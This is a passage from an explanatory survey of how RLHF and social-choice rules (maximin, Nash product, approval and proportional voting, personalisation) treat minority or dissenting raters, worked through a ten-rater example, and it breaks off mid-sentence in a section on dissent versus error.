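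The clustering test was also easy because every rater followed one of two opposite instructions. The algorithm had sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds.

### What happens when the minority shrinks?

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reran the film-review experiment with different minority shares. As the share fell, maximin produced reviews that suited the minority less and less, and its results dropped well below those of a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before the two groups came close to parity. The original experiment used a 20% minority, so it tested maximin at about the smallest share where it works.

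The maximin objective isn't to blame, since it ignores group size. The trouble is that the reward model for a small group learns from very few labels. Mukherjee and colleagues assume a linear reward with $d$ weights and use a standard bound, in which the error in a group's weights is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of labels from the group and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Shrinking a group from 20% of the data to 1% makes this about 4.5 times as large. Pooled training doesn't have this problem because its one reward model learns from everybody's labels.

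Maximin magnifies the harm from this error. Whenever the small group appears to be worst off, the algorithm trains the whole policy on that group's unreliable reward model. In a related experiment with a 1% minority, the majority scored 0.445 under maximin, compared with the 0.848 it would have scored if the true rewards were known. If the faulty model instead overstates how well the minority is doing, the algorithm optimizes for another group and the minority gets no protection.

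Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many labels it takes to identify the worst-off group. Their estimate relies on a lemma that equates this group with the one whose ideal policy is most random. The lemma can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether it is worst off without changing its ideal policy.

### Learning from the other raters

Raters who disagree about one thing may agree about many others. Most people, for example, want a correct answer, whether or not they want a long one. SharedRep-RLHF uses this agreement by writing a group's weights as $\theta_u = Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ describes a small number $K$ of traits, such as brevity or correctness, and the method estimates it from all the labels. It then needs the group's own labels only to estimate the $K$ numbers in $w_u$, which measure how much the group cares about each trait.

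The idea is sensible, but the paper's theory overstates its benefit. The error bound shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few labels the group supplied. This can't be right for a group that supplied none, because nothing in the data would determine $w_u$.

A more careful version appears in Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which they have since revised. They study several "parties", each of which may be one person or a whole group, and assume that the developer knows which party supplied each label. Their method also learns shared traits, then picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data. For the maximin objective, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the worst-off party's expected reward is below the best achievable by at most a constant times

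$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Each of the $M$ parties has $n$ labels, and there are $r$ shared traits and $d$ original features. $C^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the kinds of responses the best policy would give.

The middle term comes from learning the traits, and it shrinks as more parties join because every party's labels help to learn them. The $r^2$ term comes from learning what one party thinks of those traits, so adding other parties does not reduce it. If parties supply different numbers of labels, $n$ is the smallest of those numbers. With 23 parties supplying 3,000 labels each and one supplying 150, the guarantee is the same as if every party had supplied 150.

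A lone dissenter could count as a party, but the theorem requires the number of comparisons from each party, $n$, to be much larger than the number of features, $d$. Reward models built on language models typically have hundreds or thousands of features, so the theorem gives no guarantee for someone who labelled a few dozen comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also consider only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, and they fix the unknown constant by assuming it is the same for every party.

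Their experiments are small simulations without a language model. In the main simulation, 24 parties form three clusters of eight and choose among nine responses to each of three prompts. Learning shared traits worked better than fitting each party separately. The two pooled methods still had a large shortfall even with 3,000 or more labels per party. The policies here maximised the Nash product, though they also beat pooling on the worst-off party's welfare.

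### Did shared traits help the minority?

SharedRep-RLHF includes experiments on language models. In its film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. Both groups valued brevity, the kind of overlap the method should exploit. The second test used school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Both groups gave 20% weight to correct answers, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

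| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Maximin with true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

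On reviews, sharing helps at every minority size, most of all when the minority is tiny. On mathematics, where the conflict is sharper, it helps at minority shares up to 10% but does slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. Borrowing from the majority is useful when a group has hardly any labels of its own, but may hurt once it has enough.

Some of the mathematics results are odd, though. MaxMin-RLHF worked better for a 1% minority than for a 5% one, and SharedRep-RLHF did worse as the minority supplied more data. The reported margins of error are only a few thousandths, so they probably don't include variation between training runs, and I wouldn't conclude much from any single result.

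A third test used HH-RLHF prompts and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The minority wanted only helpful answers, while the majority put 70% weight on harmlessness. The majority was the worse-off group in this test. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF gave the minority a higher score than the other method did (0.017 against −0.038) but gave the majority a lower one (−0.329 against −0.119). Both methods are meant to raise the lowest score, and by that standard SharedRep-RLHF did worse.

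### Protecting the group with the worst loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, take a different approach, which skips the reward model. They start from direct preference optimisation, compute its average loss separately for each known group, and minimise the largest of these:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\; L_g(\pi).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that group counts for more in later updates. Each loss is an average within the group, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage merely because it has fewer labels.

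Maximin training on prediction loss protects the group whose choices the policy predicts worst, which may not be the group with the lowest welfare. Suppose the members of one group split 60 to 40 on every comparison and those of another split 90 to 10. Even a policy that predicted these splits exactly would have a loss of 0.67 on the first group and 0.33 on the second. The algorithm would keep favouring the first group even though its predictions for that group could not improve.

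The difference also shows up in the ten-rater example. If A and B are the only options and the policy can't tell who is asking, a shift toward A raises the dissenter's loss and a shift toward B raises the loss of the other nine. The largest loss is therefore smallest when the policy stays at the starting model. If the starting model answered A 95% of the time, the trained model would too, whereas maximin over utilities would split evenly between A and B. But the loss depends only on differences between responses, so the unknown constant doesn't affect it.

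Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer A to the nine and B to the dissenter. This is closer to personalisation than to compromise, and it requires knowing which group a user belongs to.

Their main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on real people's survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method reduced the worst country's loss and raised the lowest accuracy, compared with a standard method that ignored groups. A group can be outnumbered without being badly served, since China supplied the least data (12%) but wasn't among the two worst-served countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, those two were Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data.

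The experiment couldn't protect dissenters within a country, because the researchers used the country's most popular answer to each question as the preferred response. This discards minority answers before training begins, as a majority vote on labels does.

### Newer evidence

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also uses real human votes, taken from leaderboards such as LMArena, where people compare answers from different AI models. It looks for a lottery over existing models that does well even for the groups it serves worst, rather than training a new model. Strengthening this protection raised the worst-off group's win rate on held-out votes and left the best-off groups slightly worse off. The resulting lottery gave some probability to models that were weaker overall but stronger with the neglected groups. This result is encouraging for protecting groups in real preference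 data, but choosing between finished models is much easier than learning a small group's reward and training a policy on it.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence from a small simulation. Its 60 simulated raters preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and made 971 comparisons in total. One pooled reward model agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Clustering the raters and fitting a separate model to each cluster raised this to 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

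Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters. Because the groups were equal in size, the results can't show what happens to an outnumbered group, though they may show that averaging incompatible preferences makes a poor reward model. The researchers also did not go on to train a policy.

### One dissenter and two clusters

None of these experiments isolates a single dissenting rater. Working through MaxMin-RLHF's clustering step shows what could happen to one.

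Suppose the ten raters also disagree about length. The dissenter and five of the nine like short answers, while the other four like long ones. All ten answer without error, and the developer asks for two clusters. The algorithm could separate the dissenter from everyone else, or it could sort the raters by length. The table shows the loss that remains after fitting in each case, per comparison that each rater makes on a topic.

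| Clusters | Remaining disagreement | Remaining loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dissenter; the other nine | 5 to 4 about length | 6.2 per length comparison |
| Six who like short answers; four who like long ones | 5 to 1 about meat | 2.7 per meat comparison |

Sorting by length fits the data better if more than about 30% of the comparisons concern length. The dissenter then belongs to a cluster of six, whose reward model scores A above B by $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. The other cluster's model scores A higher by an even wider margin, so maximin has no conflict to settle and a strongly optimised policy nearly always answers A. Repeating the assignment step doesn't help, because the other cluster's model fits the dissenter's choices even less well.

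This becomes much more likely in a larger pool. If 999 raters agree about meat but split 555 to 444 on length, sorting raters by length fits better once about 1% of the comparisons concern length. One person's dissent adds so little to the total loss that almost any other disagreement will determine the second cluster instead.

The algorithm could still put the dissenter alone in a cluster, because that arrangement is also stable and the outcome depends on the starting reward models. So under maximin, the same labels can give the dissenter either almost no say or half the say. A developer could give every rater their own cluster so that no one is absorbed, but each reward model would then have to learn from one person's labels.

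## Do approval voting and proportional rules protect the dissenter?

Approval voting requires only each rater's verdict on which responses are acceptable, not a separate reward model for each rater or a way of sorting raters into groups. With one winner, it is the additive rule with every utility rounded to 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable).

The result depends on where raters draw the line. The table counts approvals for the ten raters under three standards.

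| Raters accept | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only their favourite | 9 | 1 | 0 | A |
| anything worth at least 0.75 | 9 | 1 | 9 | A and C tie |
| anything worth at least 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | C |

At the most generous standard, C wins by one vote, and the dissenter gets a response worth 0.7 to them. All nine others accept A, so C wins only if the dissenter and all nine accept it. If one of the nine rejects C, the two responses tie, and if two reject it, A wins. In a pool of 1,000 with one dissenter, all 999 others would have to accept C for it to win. With 100 like-minded dissenters in that pool, C needs approval from only 801 of the other 900. If A and B are the only options, there is no compromise, and A wins nine to one.

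Approvals contain some information about how much a rater values an option, which error-free comparisons leave out. A rater who values C at 0.8 is much more likely to call it acceptable than one who values it at 0.1.

### Lotteries over acceptable responses

Approval voting gives B no probability when raters approve only their favourites. Aziz and colleagues discuss two rules that would give B 10%.

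The conditional utilitarian rule divides the probability equally among the raters, so each of the ten controls 10%. Each rater's share goes to whichever response they accept that has the most approvals overall, with ties split equally. The majority's nine shares go to A and the dissenter's goes to B. If all ten also accept C, every share goes to C. This resembles the random-rater rule, except that when a rater accepts several responses, the other raters' approvals decide among them.

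The Nash product rule picks the lottery with the largest product of expected utilities, $\prod_i U_i$, or equivalently the largest sum of their logarithms. If the policy answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, each of the nine gets $p$ and the dissenter gets $1-p$. The rule therefore maximises

$$9\ln p + \ln(1-p).$$

The slope, $9/p - 1/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.9$. C gets nothing because nobody accepts it. The rule can't leave anyone with nothing, because a product is zero if any factor is zero, but the nine together still count nine times as much as the dissenter.

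Aziz and colleagues prove that under both rules, whenever raters fall into camps with no acceptable response in common, each camp gets a probability equal to its share of the pool. Disagreements within one camp don't affect the other camps' shares. Under maximin, the share that a hundred like-minded dissenters get in a pool of 1,000 depends on how many different opinions the other 900 hold. Under these two rules, they get 10% however many opinions the others hold. But a lone dissenter in that pool gets only 0.1%.

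The Nash rule and the conditional utilitarian rule can differ when raters' tastes overlap. Suppose five raters judge four responses. One accepts only Z, one accepts X and Z, one Y and Z, one W and X, and one W and Y. The conditional utilitarian rule gives Z 60%, W 20%, and X and Y 10% each. Moving X's 10% and Y's 10% so that W and Z each gain 10% would raise the first rater's chance of an acceptable response from 60% to 70% and leave the other four raters' chances unchanged. Under the Nash rule, no such improvement is ever possible. The Nash rule also gives a stronger guarantee to groups whose members have similar but not identical tastes. If every member of a group accepts some common response, the members' average probability of getting an acceptable response is at least the group's share of the pool. The conditional utilitarian rule, however, is easier to compute and gives no rater a reason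 to lie.

### The Nash product with graded utilities

With the example's full utilities, the Nash product rule finds the compromise without needing a line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the policy answers C with probability $c$ and A otherwise. Each of the nine gets $1 - 0.2c$ and the dissenter gets $0.7c$, so the rule maximises

$$9\ln(1-0.2c) + \ln(0.7c).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $1.8c = 1 - 0.2c$, so $c = 0.5$ and the policy answers A half the time and C half the time. Adding some B would lower the product. The next table compares this lottery with those of the other rules.

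| Rule | Lottery | Each of the nine | The dissenter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | always A | 1 | 0 |
| Random rater | A 90%, B 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nash product | A 50%, C 50% | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Maximin | C 91%, B 9% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On average, the nine lose as much under the Nash product lottery as they do when following a random rater, but the dissenter gets three and a half times as much. Following a random rater selects B one time in ten, and each of the nine loses a full point when it does, whereas they lose only 0.2 points when C is selected.

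The rule also guarantees every rater a minimum. At the best lottery, shifting a little probability to any response $y$ can't raise the sum of logarithms, which means that

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(y)}{U_i} \le n.$$

If all utilities are non-negative, no single term can exceed $n$, so every rater's expected utility is at least $1/n$ of what their favourite response is worth to them. In the ten-rater example, this guarantees the dissenter 0.1, and they actually get 0.35 because a compromise exists. In a pool of $n$ raters with one dissenter, C's probability is $5/n$, or 0.5% for 1,000 raters.

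Multiplying utilities, unlike adding them, doesn't require a common unit. Doubling all of the dissenter's utilities doubles the product for every lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. But the rule needs a zero point. If we add 1 to each of the dissenter's utilities, so that A is worth 1 to them, C 1.7 and B 2, the best lottery is always A, because the dissenter now appears well enough off without help. Pairwise labels can't distinguish the original utilities from the shifted ones, so a developer who multiplies separately fitted rewards has the same problem as one who takes their minimum.

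### Sharing out several places

Influence can also be divided without a lottery. A system could show the user several responses, or a developer could train several reward models, and a rule could divide those places among the raters.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines the standard condition for elections that fill a committee. When $n$ voters choose $k$ winners, justified representation requires that in any group of at least $n/k$ voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one member approves a winner. If ten raters choose two outputs, a group needs five members to qualify for this protection, and if they choose five outputs, it needs two. A lone rater qualifies only when $k = n$, which means ten outputs for ten raters and 1,000 for a pool of 1,000. In the larger pool, a group of 100 dissenters needs ten outputs.

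Counting approvals doesn't meet this condition. If 51% of voters approve one set of $k$ candidates and 49% approve a completely different set, the 51% fill every place. Proportional approval voting avoids this by making each further winner worth less to the same voter. A voter who approves $j$ of the winners contributes

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1j$$

to the committee's score, and the committee with the highest total wins. The Danish scholar Thorvald Thiele proposed it in the nineteenth century.

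Suppose there are ten places, the nine accept many paraphrases of A, and the dissenter accepts only versions of B. The first paraphrase of A adds 9 points, the second adds 4.5, and the tenth would add only 0.9, which is less than the 1 point added by the first version of B. The rule therefore picks nine versions of A and one of B, while ordinary approval voting would pick ten versions of A. For large $j$ the sum above is close to $\ln j + 0.58$, so the rule approximates the Nash product for whole places and splits them the same way.

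When only one response is chosen, proportional approval voting picks the one with the most approvals, as ordinary approval voting does. So it can't help the dissenter if the developer wants one fixed answer to one question.

### Spreading the dissenter's share over many prompts

A model answers many questions, though, so a developer could let the dissenter's preference decide a share of the prompts. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) studies this problem and opens with the example of a developer who picks one response per prompt as a training target. If half of the annotators always want the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious, picking the response with the most first choices satisfies the same half every time.

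They use a condition from earlier work on repeated voting. If a group $S$ agrees on an acceptable response in $k$ rounds, then over the whole sequence it can claim at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{k\,|S|}{n} \right\rfloor$$

rounds in which some member accepts the winner. A quarter of the voters who agree in twelve rounds can claim three. One rater in ten always agrees with themselves and can claim one round in ten. One rater in 1,000 has to wait for 1,000 prompts.

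The dissenter's claim can be met entirely on prompts where everyone already agrees. Suppose the dissenter agrees with everyone else on 90 prompts out of 100. They can claim ten acceptable answers, and following the majority already gives them 90, so the condition requires nothing on the ten disputed prompts. To protect the dissenter there, a developer would have to identify the disputed prompts and apply the condition to those alone.

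Rankings also don't show which responses a rater finds acceptable. Hazon and colleagues respond by requiring a sequence of answers to be proportional no matter how far down their rankings raters accept responses. This requirement can rule out a compromise. Suppose the ten raters face ten prompts like the one about meat. Answering A nine times and B once is proportional whether raters accept their top one, two or three responses. Always answering C isn't, because if only first choices are acceptable, the nine are entitled to nine rounds and get none. Yet the dissenter averages 0.7 when the answer is always C, compared with 0.1 under the proportional sequence.

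If the line can also differ between raters and prompts, no method can always meet the condition exactly. Serial dictatorship, in which raters take turns choosing, falls short by a limited number of rounds. Hazon and colleagues prove that no other method has a smaller worst-case shortfall, even one that sees all the preferences in advance.

### Approving whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies these rules to trained policies, so each person approves or rejects entire policies instead of single responses. The developer chooses a threshold $\alpha$, and a person approves a policy if they like it at least as much as a share $\alpha$ of all possible policies. Approval depends only on how each person ranks policies, so the unknown constants and units in their rewards don't affect it.

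In the ten-rater example, the possible policies are all the lotteries over A, B and C. The dissenter prefers always answering C to 70% of them, and each of the other nine raters prefers it to 80%. If raters approve any policy they prefer to at least 70% of the lotteries, all ten approve always answering C. If the threshold is above about 73%, no lottery has everyone's approval, and the most approvals any lottery can get is nine. If the developer then breaks ties by total utility, as the researchers did in their experiments, the chosen policy always answers A. The developer now sets the approval threshold instead of the raters, but whether the dissenter gets anything still depends on where it is set.

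Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy has everyone's approval at any threshold up to $1/e$, or about 37%. This guarantee gives dissenters little protection, because for a single prompt, picking a response uniformly at random already meets it.

Their experiments simulated an inspector who could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Inequality, measured by the Gini index (0 when everyone does equally well), was 0.44 under the additive rule, which almost ignored one person, and 0.29 under the egalitarian rule. It was 0.12 under approval voting with an 80% threshold and 0.08 with a 90% threshold. Inequality was high under the egalitarian rule partly because people's rewards were on different scales, which approval of policies is designed not to depend on. But five people with five separate interests are a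 much easier case than nine against one. With a 100% threshold, people approved only their ideal policy, and approval voting ignored almost everybody.

### Proportional training from pooled labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to achieve proportionality from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them. Their condition, population-proportional alignment, requires each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. Pooled comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to every rival, so the share can't exceed $y$'s lowest win rate,

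$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z).$$

The method gives each response a probability proportional to $u(y)$.

With only A and B, the lowest win rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the policy answers A 90% of the time and B 10%. With all three responses, the lowest win rates are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C, and dividing each by their sum gives 82%, 9% and 9%. The dissenter therefore gets B or C 18% of the time. Standard training on the same labels, with β = 0.1, would almost never produce B or C.

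The guarantee weakens as the list of responses grows, and labelling errors make this worse. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of comparisons, and the list also includes 20 responses that all ten consider worse than C. Each has a lowest win rate of about 0.05, so together they would get almost half of the probability. Kim and colleagues allow the developer to sharpen the policy by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{s\,u(y)}$, where a larger $s$ favours responses with broad support. This would make the bad responses less likely, but at $s = 10$ it would also cut B's probability in the three-response example to about one in 27,000.

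The tests used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the results with no sharpening. "Proportionality" is the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its share of first choices, so 1 would be perfect. The win rate is how often raters prefer the policy's answer to a baseline, either a random film or the original model's answer.

| Test | Proportionality, new method | Proportionality, standard training | Win rate, new method | Win rate, standard training |
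| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films | 0.49 | 0 | 60% | 78% |
| Favourite colours | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Expert or simple answers | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style of answers | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

On films, the worst-served group got about half of its proportional share instead of nothing. The language-model results are weaker. In the colour test, where the researchers could read the probabilities directly from the model, the worst-served group got less than a tenth of its share. In the other two tests, GPT-4.1 had to classify the answers, so small differences may not mean much.

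### Writing a representative set of statements

A language model can also write options that existing responses don't offer. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses one to summarise a population's opinions in $k$ statements. The method asks the model for the statement that best satisfies some group of $n/k$ people, judged by the group's least satisfied member. It then sets those people aside and repeats the process with the rest.

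When the ten raters have two places to fill and only the three original responses to choose from, the method first picks A for five of the nine. That leaves the other four and the dissenter. A is worth nothing to the dissenter and B is worth nothing to the four, so the method picks C, which is worth at least 0.7 to all five. The result, one A and one C, matches the Nash product lottery. The dissenter does well here because the last group had to include them. The formal guarantee, a stronger form of justified representation, covers only groups of at least five, and showing A twice would also have satisfied it.

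Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and assigned each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but it is evidence about showing people a set of views. A chatbot that has to give one answer would still need a rule for choosing among the five.

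### Ensembles of reward models

A developer could instead keep several reward models and train a policy on each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the reward models so that, for every pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The method learns these models from pooled labels without identifying raters or groups. The system can then show answers from every policy, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random for each request.

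Two reward models are enough for the ten raters. One ranks A, C, B, with a weight of 90%, and the other ranks B, C, A, with a weight of 10%. Picking a policy at random by weight then gives B 10% of the time. Strong optimisation doesn't reduce this share, because it pushes each policy toward the option its reward model ranks first and leaves the weights unchanged.

An ensemble can leave out the dissenter and still look accurate. Halpern and colleagues measure the average squared gap between the share of raters who prefer a response and the share of reward models that prefer it. They prove that an error of $\varepsilon$ requires only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, an ensemble without the dissenter's model predicts that everyone does, which is a squared error of just 0.01. With one dissenter in 1,000, the error would be one in a million.

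The researchers also show how to remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population much more often than the best single model would. The majority's model disagrees with a random rater 10% of the time and the dissenter's 90% of the time, so any cut-off below nine times the lowest possible disagreement rate removes the dissenter's model. They want to exclude extreme views that most people would reject, but the disagreement rate measures only how unusual a view is, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmful view from a harmless one that few people share.

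Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, look for exact guarantees when reducing $n$ rankings to $k$. If at least $t \cdot n/k$ people put a response among their top few, the $k$ rankings can always be chosen so that at least $t$ of them do the same. The corresponding guarantee for every pairwise comparison cannot always be met. Either guarantee would cover a lone rater only when $k = n$, in which case no compression is needed.

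*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that fits a reward function to every annotator by mixing a small number of shared components, then filters these functions into a "jury". The dissenter gets their own reward function, but whether it influences the final model depends on the filter.

### A model for every user

The most direct way to avoid overruling anyone is to give each user a personalised model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If the ten raters were users with personalised models, nine would get A, the dissenter would get B, and everyone would have a utility of 1, which no rule for a shared policy can achieve.

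A developer can personalize a model without training a complete one for each person, either by storing a small set of adjustments for each user or by putting a description of the user's preferences in the prompt. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, methods that learn a reward for each user usually model it as a mixture of shared components, so a few comparisons are enough to estimate that user's mixture. The learned reward would still fit a dissenter poorly if their view isn't a mixture of those components.

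Critics of personalisation argue that shared behaviour makes a model accountable. If everyone's model behaves differently, auditors can't easily check it and users can't expect equal treatment. Personalised models might also tell people only what they already believe. Gârbacea replies that developers can personalise within limits. Tone, length and level of detail mainly affect the user, so the user should decide them. Factual accuracy and the handling of content that could harm other people should stay the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, which would include the ethics of eating meat, Gârbacea would allow personalisation with safeguards such as exposure to other views.

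Even under this reply, some decisions have to be made jointly. Suppose raters disagree about whether a model should help a user write a harsh public review of a named person. Giving each user the policy they prefer doesn't settle this, because other people's choices affect the person under review. A dissenter who thinks the model should refuse isn't helped by a personal model that refuses. People can also disagree about which topics belong on the universal list. Gârbacea suggests settling that through open deliberation that people can contest, but the group still needs a rule for cases where nine members agree and one does not.

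## Can preference data show that a rater holds a minority view?

Every rule that protects a minority assumes that the developer knows the minority exists. A developer usually starts with a large set of comparisons, often with only one or two from each rater and no record of who made them. Such data sometimes can't show that anyone dissents, however many raters take part.

### One comparison from each rater

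Suppose each rater compares A and B once. A wins half the time if everybody is indifferent and picks at random, but also if half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues explain that egalitarian rules need to tell these cases apart. A model that always answers A gives half of the split population their worst response, but the indifferent population is equally happy with either answer.

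Raters' errors don't help. In Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and raters make Bradley–Terry errors. Half of the raters have weights $\theta$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-\theta$. If two responses differ in utility by $x$ for the first half, a random rater picks the first response with probability

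$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(x) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-x) = \tfrac12.$$

Every pair of responses therefore ties, whatever $\theta$ is. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar population to show what information the developer loses. Every response has an average utility of zero, but some please one half of the population and upset the other, while others leave both halves unmoved. A rule that penalises inequality would choose a response that leaves both unmoved, but the developer can't tell from the labels which responses those are.

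Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest total utility. Their proof assumes that every rater's weights have the same overall size. Gölz and colleagues showed that labels can't reliably identify that response when raters can differ in how strongly they care.

The problem also affects smaller minorities. For example, suppose responses differ in length and in their stance on eating meat. In population 1, 90% of raters want a response that defends meat-eating, 10% want one that opposes it, and nobody cares about length. In population 2, 80% want a response that defends meat-eating, 10% care only that the response is short, and 10% care only that it is long. The table shows what happens if raters see two pairs of responses.

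| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer "defends, short" to "opposes, long" | 90% | 90% |
| Prefer "defends, long" to "opposes, short" | 90% | 90% |
| Pick the defence both times | 90% | 80% |
| Pick the opposing response both times | 10% | 0% |
| Pick one of each | 0% | 20% |

One label per rater reveals only the first two rows, which are identical for the two populations. Every other pair would match too if indifferent raters pick at random. Yet the populations need different policies. In population 1, a tenth of the raters reject any defence of meat-eating. In population 2, nobody opposes a defence, so softening it would protect no one, and one of medium length would suit nearly everyone.

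More sophisticated fitting doesn't solve this. Reward-model training minimises an average loss over the data, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method of this kind can reliably estimate how much raters differ without information about who gave each label, even with unlimited data.

### Two comparisons, or a choice of three

The last three rows of the table separate the populations, but they require two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough in general. Let $q$ be the difference between two responses' features, drawn evenly from all directions. If we average $q$ over all comparisons, counting zero whenever a rater with weights $\theta$ picks the second response, we get $c\,\theta$ for a known constant $c$. Averaging over raters then gives the average weights. With two independent comparisons $q_1$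 and $q_2$ per rater, we can average the products $q_1 q_2^\top$ over all raters, counting zero unless the rater picks the first response both times. The result is

$$c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^\top\big],$$

which shows how the weights vary across raters. More surprisingly, two comparisons per rater determine the whole distribution of weights, so a third is never necessary in principle.

The theorem requires utilities that are linear in known features, weights of equal size, pairs of responses that differ in every possible direction, and an unlimited supply of raters. Under slightly stricter conditions, one answer per rater is enough if the rater also reports whether the preference is strong. Nvidia already collects such answers on a scale from −3 to +3, but the theorem assumes that "strong" means the same to every rater.

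A choice among three responses can also work. Suppose raters choose their favourite from A, B and the compromise C. If they are indifferent, each response gets a third of the choices. If half of them rank A, C, B and the other half rank B, C, A, then A and B get half each and C gets none. Every pairwise comparison would still tie in both cases. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics, which says that one such choice per rater identifies the distribution of weights under these conditions:

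- The distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails.
- The features of the responses vary enough in every direction.
- Which responses a rater sees is unrelated to that rater's preferences.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It assumes that the utilities of all responses follow a joint normal distribution across raters. The correlations show, for example, whether people who like A tend to dislike B. Infinitely many sets of means and correlations fit any set of pairwise win rates, but only one fits the best-of-three choices, once the developer fixes an arbitrary zero and scale. But a normal distribution has no separate cluster for a dissenter, so it poorly describes a group in which nine people agree and one doesn't.

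Chidambaram and colleagues tested how much this helps with finite data by simulating users with three personalities. Two were exact opposites, each held by 30% of users, and each user made one choice. The table shows how accurately the best of the resulting models predicted each personality's preferences.

| Data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
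| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option helped the two opposed groups, but it closed less than a third of the gap to what a developer who knows everyone's personality could achieve. These groups were also large, and a 1% minority would be much harder to find.

All of these theorems concern the mix of preferences in a population, so a developer could learn that 10% of raters oppose meat-eating without knowing which ones. Chidambaram and colleagues note that recovering one person's weights requires at least as many varied comparisons from that person as there are features, which could mean thousands. Even complete knowledge of everyone's choices would not reveal the constant in each rater's utilities, so maximin would still need a zero point.

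### Dissent or error?

A rater who picks B when the others pick A may hold a different value, may have misread the task, or may have clicked carelessly. Asking the same person again helps to rule out carelessness. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code each answer as +1 or −1 and let $\tau$ be the variance across raters of their average answer, which measures lasting disagreement. If errors are independent, then

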